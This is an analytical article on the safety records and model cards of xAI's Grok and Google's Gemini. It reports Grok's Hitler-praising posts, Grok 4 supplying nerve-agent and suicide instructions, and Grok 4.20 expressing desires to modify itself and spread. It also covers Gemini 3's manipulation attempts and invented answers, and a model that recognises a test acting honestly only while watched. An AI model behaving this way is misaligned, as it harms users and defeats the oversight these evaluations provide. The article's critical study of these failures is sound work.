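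Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought this was too cynical. He argued that an AI calling itself MechaHitler makes the campaign against "woke" AI look bad and alienates powerful people, so it served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions. X had also immediately removed Grok's ability to post. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. He thought what Musk did want was probably "rather vile", but that Musk would have prevented this result if he had seen it coming.

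Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz make the stronger argument about intention. The quick shutdown shows that Musk's company didn't want these posts in public, though it doesn't show what Musk privately believes. Medlock's claim is also hard to test, because almost any right-wing output could count as a reflection of Musk. Some readers had made a similar claim about the Gemini pictures in 2024.

Read offered a more interesting version of Medlock's idea in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* He accepted that the prompt and the training data probably both played a part, and suggested that Grok was also "trying very hard to be like Elon Musk". This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since a model could imitate its owner badly without the owner wanting any of it. In the same week, Grok had answered a question about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk, which fits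 Read's suggestion. Mowshowitz didn't know what had caused that reply, but saw it as more evidence that someone was tampering with what Grok treated as true.

### What he concluded about xAI

Mowshowitz was glad that the failure had happened in public, where people could study and cite it, and with what he considered minimal harm. The user about whom Grok had written violent fantasies might not have called the harm minimal, but Mowshowitz was comparing it with what a more capable system could do.

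Mowshowitz argued that changing a model's politics takes carefully prepared training examples, and that xAI could not do it by dropping "crude anvils" on the model. He quoted a researcher who posts as Roon, who said that making even a centrist model takes great care, perhaps thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions. A test of Grok 4 by a user who writes as Tracing Woodgrains gave this some support. The user had several models analyse some notes on education and found Grok 4's reading "substantially more Woke" than those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

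Mowshowitz also thought people should trust xAI less. He saw "an extremely clear pattern" of irresponsible failures and wondered whether Grok could still write secure code. This worry reverses the emergent misalignment experiment, in which training a model on insecure code led it to express bad opinions, and he offered no evidence that Grok's code had gotten worse. His point about the pattern of failures is much stronger, since xAI had promised in May to check its prompts better and then had a worse prompt failure in July.

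Within days, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar deals. Mowshowitz was happy for the department to try different companies' models, but he wanted Grok kept away from classified documents and anything critical to national security.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should talk less about AI going wrong, because future models will read what they write. Mowshowitz accepted that this feedback is a real problem but thought Cowen's remedy was absurd. He estimated that at least 98% of what caused Grok's trouble had nothing to do with people warning about AI. The number is a guess, but it is hard to see how Grok would have picked up its behavior from those warnings.

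He was more sympathetic to the writer Sarah Constantin's distinction between a company being too careless to prevent a known problem and nobody knowing how to prevent it. Mowshowitz thought both were true. No one can yet guarantee how a model will behave whatever users do, but stopping it from praising Hitler is "not this hard". The incident is therefore better evidence about xAI than about the limits of alignment research.

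### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, the day after the worst posts. Users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that you could "watch it literally do a search on X" for what Musk had said.

xAI gave a plausible explanation. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk thought. A similar problem affected its name. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. xAI changed the system prompt, and Willison (2025) picked out a new line telling Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis".

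Mowshowitz likened xAI's quick patches to whack-a-mole ("Is that a mole? Give it a good whack"). He accepted that such a patch is sometimes the best option available, but thought these left the underlying problems in place. He was thankful that xAI hadn't applied them before release, because the failures were useful evidence about the model. He also found Grok 4's safeguards against dangerous requests very easy to bypass. Researchers at other labs complained that xAI had released the model without a safety report.

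Mowshowitz judged that Grok 4 "does better on tests than in the real world". xAI had put enormous computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. He thought this had made Grok 4 good at problems that resemble exam questions and less good at everything else.

Mowshowitz's comparison of two Grok 4 scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions, is weaker than it looks. xAI advertised a score of 44.4%, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 24%. But xAI got the higher score by giving software tools to Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version that runs several copies of the model at once. *Musk's Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise* reported that the ordinary Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools by xAI's own count, which nearly matches the independent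 result. The gap reflects xAI's choice of which score to advertise more than any failure of the model to do what xAI claimed.

Other results from that month support him better:

- On Yupp, a site where people compare models on their own requests, Grok 4 came 66th, behind Grok 3. Yupp blamed its slowness, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the site's top-rated model was extremely slow too.
- Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found some of xAI's charts misleading. For example, xAI had let the model use Python in two competitions that contestants are meant to do by hand. Epoch AI added that this didn't undermine its overall conclusion about the model.

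Willison reported that Grok 4 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's combined index, with 73 points against 70 each for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz didn't dispute that Grok 4 was in the same class as its rivals in its strongest areas. He added it to the models he consulted regularly, but had so far found it useful only for questions about Grok itself.

### Sexualized images in January 2026

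At the start of 2026, Grok was reported to have generated sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Some coverage treated Grok as sorry, but its account also dismissed the images as "just pixels" in a post and suggested that anyone upset should log off.

Orland (2026) warned in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* against treating such posts as a real apology. A chatbot can write a remorseful or defiant statement on request, and the public can't learn from either what xAI knew or what it would change. During the MechaHitler episode, when users were asking Grok to explain its own behaviour, Mowshowitz had similarly told readers not to rely on its answers.

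## Safety reports for Gemini and Grok, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Google and xAI each released a leading model before publishing its model card, Google by about three weeks and xAI by six. Mowshowitz thought both companies had fallen short, but he criticized xAI much more harshly because he found so little in its documents.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later. The eight-page card had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document about the tests. Google had found that the model's abilities had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but had not yet reached a dangerous level.

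At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating an international safety pledge. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Harry Booth, the journalist who broke the story, also reported that Google had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after releasing it publicly.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #131 Part 2* that it "certainly seems plausible" that Google had broken its pledges. Google had called the release "experimental", but he rejected that distinction because, in his view, a company has released a model once the public can use it for a modest fee. He added that Google was far from the worst offender on safety information, though he did not think it was keeping its commitments.

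His definition is more useful. If a company can use a label to postpone a safety document, it can postpone the document for as long as it likes, and people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro regardless of its label. The test results were fairly reassuring, but nobody outside Google could have known that in March.

### "Worse Than MechaHitler"

xAI released Grok 4 in July with no card at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, set this against Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI.

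Mowshowitz covered xAI's safety practices in a section of *AI #125* headed "Worse Than MechaHitler". The heading reflects the view of Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that Grok's Hitler posts were "the smallest problem". Barak complained that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous abilities, and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. Grok 4 gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. xAI had also launched animated "companions", which Barak thought amplified the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots. He argued that testing models and publishing the results is a habit, and that companies that don't form it on small risks won't have it for large ones.

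Mowshowitz praised Barak for speaking up but called his criticism "entirely too generous". He thought what Barak asked for, and what OpenAI itself did, was obviously necessary but clearly not enough.

Mowshowitz based his own case on what Grok 4 would do for anyone with a $30 subscription. A user who posts as Eleventhsavi0r had asked it how to make a nerve agent. Grok identified the request as dangerous and illegal, then researched the subject and supplied pages of instructions. It gave similar help with suicide methods and plague. "There is no jail to break out of," Mowshowitz wrote. He expected the lack of any check on suicide advice to lead to a death unless xAI fixed it quickly. These are good reasons to consider the missing safeguards a more serious problem than the posts, which were vile but didn't include instructions for poisoning people.

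Some people replied that all this information was already on Google. Mowshowitz thought this missed the point, though he acknowledged that the test had not reached the material that is most dangerous at scale.

Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, and OpenAI gains when xAI looks reckless, but anyone could check whether a card existed. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that the critics accused xAI of refusing to publish safety research and of possibly not having done any. Without a card, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had withheld its safety research or never done any.

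### xAI's two thresholds

xAI released the Grok 4 card and a new Risk Management Framework on 20 August. It had published a draft framework in February and promised an update within three months, so the framework was late too.

xAI's framework (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, using a set of questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. And it had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

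MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Testers put the model in a situation that pushes it towards a false answer, then ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believes. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, they count the answer as a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

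The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, and Grok 4 scored 0.43. A model passes if it scores below 0.5, so it could lie on 490 questions out of 1,000 and still pass. It could also evade or refuse to answer the other 510, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticized the framework in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He thought a 50% limit would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing, and he didn't think it did. He worried most about a model with goals of its own that behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model could notice the test and answer honestly. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it has secret goals. Stein-Perlman preferred auditing models for misalignment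 and limiting the harm a misaligned one could do.

Mowshowitz had already written that the framework did not "feel real" to him and seemed like box checking. He found no procedure, veto points or rules for deployment decisions, only a list of things xAI might do, and concluded that there was "no plan." He doubted that xAI would notice in time if a future model became dangerous, though he presumed that Grok 4 posed no substantial catastrophic risk.

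Stein-Perlman rebuked Mowshowitz for not going into enough detail. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz accepted the rebuke, quoted the critique at length and called the use of MASK "deeply, profoundly unserious".

When Stein-Perlman reposted his critique of xAI's framework on the AI Lab Watch blog a week later, he said that xAI hadn't replied and that he had heard no disagreements. Under the original post, one commenter argued that no modern model would mistake the zoo question for anything but a test. Another thought the word "assistant" might make the role more believable, but agreed that the model would probably be suspicious. xAI had itself warned in the framework that a model may change its behaviour when it recognizes a test.

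The MASK threshold's main strength was that outsiders could catch xAI breaking it, and they soon did. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose card listed a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable of dangerous tasks than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be a sensible argument about risk, but the framework made no exception for weaker models or programming models, and xAI didn't acknowledge that it had exceeded its own limit.

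xAI didn't say whether its 1-in-20 threshold applied when users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and can be reused once they work. An average over a fixed set of questions is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

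Stein-Perlman also found that Grok 4 would still explain how to synthesize sarin after xAI had announced its safeguards, though it stopped about a week later. He noticed that xAI had removed a paragraph from the card without changing the date, and nobody has explained why. According to the deleted paragraph, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Grok 4 without its safeguards and found a plausible risk that it could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models.

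### What Google tested in Gemini 3

Google did better with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Mowshowitz could review a model card and a separate safety report within days of the launch, whereas the detailed document for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken more than a month.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels and was acceptable to release. At a critical capability level, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold below each level as an early warning.

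| Area | What Google found | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, but too little new detail to help a poorly resourced attacker much | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than material not made by AI, with no significant gain over earlier models | Not reached |
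| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but substantially below the threshold | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None reported |

Mowshowitz accepted the overall conclusion but complained that Google repeatedly "hides the football", meaning that it withheld key information or made it hard to understand. The manipulation test annoyed him most. Google had 610 people talk to a chatbot or read flashcards of common arguments, and it reported odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 without the underlying success rates. An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups, so it means little without those rates. A ratio of 3.44 implies that the chatbot changed about 3% of minds if the flashcards changed 1%, but about 77% if the flashcards changed half.

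Google also disclosed that Gemini 3 tried to manipulate people at a "higher frequency" than Gemini 2.5, but not how often. Mowshowitz fairly criticized the omission and inferred that the missing numbers must be bad. That inference is less well supported, because he described the whole document as defensive corporate writing, and a company that is secretive by habit will withhold dull numbers along with alarming ones. He also objected that Google told the chatbot to persuade people and offered it manipulative tactics at the same time, so nobody could tell how much the tactics contributed.

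On cyberattacks, Mowshowitz noted that Gemini 3 had solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, up from six. In two cases it found a shortcut that Google hadn't intended, which he considered more troubling than an ordinary success. He believed the model probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down. He also complained that Google was relying on a new, harder test that it kept private. Google reported a score of zero out of 13, but readers can't judge that score without knowing how hard the challenges are.

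An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for weapons. Gemini 3 did not, but Google assessed it under a revised framework that it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google's reasoning depended heavily on the model lacking tacit knowledge, the practical know-how of laboratory work. Mowshowitz thought this might hold for now, but saw no good plan for noticing when it stopped being true. He was also frustrated that Google cited a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 without giving its results, saying only that the trial and its other tests showed no evidence of serious help to attackers.

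Finally, Google said it had tested whether its safeguards worked, but not what it found.

### Why he called it misaligned

Mowshowitz called Gemini 3 "seriously misaligned" because of how it handled ordinary requests, not because he expected it to cause a catastrophe. In his follow-up review he described it as "a vast intelligence with no spine" that would flatter users, reverse itself and make things up to produce the answer they seemed to want.

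His best evidence came from a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 got 53% of the questions right, more than any other model. But when it didn't know the answer, it made one up 88% of the time instead of saying so. So out of 100 questions, it answered about 53 correctly and 41 wrongly, and declined about six. When they didn't know, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made up an answer 51% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 48% of the time.

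Gemini 3 also had trouble accepting what year it was. When Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, tried an early version with its search tool off, it insisted that he was tricking it and dismissed his evidence of the date as AI-generated fakes. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit some nonfiction. Its reasoning treated the piece as fiction set in the future, but it didn't mention this when it returned the edits. Blair suspected that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it expected everything to be a test. Mowshowitz agreed that this paranoia was bad and thought it plausibly caused some of the hallucinations. In a similar example from Google's own safety report, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" during a test.

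Some users did not find Gemini 3 as spineless as Mowshowitz described. Anca Dragan, who works on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said her favourite thing about it was that it told her what she needed to hear instead of cheering her on. Nathan Labenz, who used it to understand his son's cancer treatment, found that it readily corrected him when he was wrong. Because users' experiences of flattery conflict, that criticism has weaker support than the criticism that the model makes things up. Mowshowitz didn't think Google had been wrong to release the model, but he wanted the company to improve its alignment, safety and disclosure.

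### An outside score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%.

This supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than Google and xAI, but not the wide gap he saw between those two. Google and xAI scored the same on identifying and analysing risks, and Stelling and colleagues ranked xAI second for describing how harm might happen. Google lost marks for vague wording and weak governance, but it was the only company to cover all four of the main risk areas that Stelling and colleagues suggested. These include manipulation, which Mowshowitz had also praised Google for covering.

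The largest difference was in risk treatment, meaning what a company commits to do about a danger. Google scored 27% and xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the 12, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint that xAI had no plan. The scores cover only written commitments, not their quality or whether companies keep them. Stelling and colleagues cited Grok 4's missing card as an example of a broken promise.

### xAI's documents in 2026

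xAI replaced its framework on 30 December 2025 with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) written to comply with a new California law. It kept both numerical thresholds unchanged.

The next April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 0.27, down from 0.43 for Grok 4. The card is much more substantial than the one Mowshowitz had dismissed. In an automated audit, xAI used software to invent situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23% for Grok 4. xAI also reported that Grok, when asked what it would do without duties or constraints, expressed desires to modify itself, become more intelligent and spread.

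xAI suggested that the better MASK score might come from the model following instructions more closely. The same trait had a cost. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. This supports Stein-Perlman's doubts about MASK, since a model can score as more honest while becoming easier for a malicious developer to misuse.

Some of the card is hard to check or wrong:

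- On AgentHarm, a test of explicitly malicious tasks, Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time. The card gives no earlier figure for comparison, but Stein-Perlman had put Grok 4's at 14%. If xAI ran the test the same way both times, the rate doubled.
- xAI wrote that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It gave no rate to compare with the 1-in-20 limit.
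- The text describes Grok 4.20 as worse than humans at a set of genetic cloning problems, but the card's own results show it ahead, by 67% to 60%.

xAI's next framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and covers four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It requires xAI to evaluate a model before wide release and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, so it has more of a procedure than the version Mowshowitz criticized. But both numerical thresholds are gone. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, without saying what score would make them unacceptable. A model as dishonest on MASK as Grok Code Fast 1 would no longer break any published limit.
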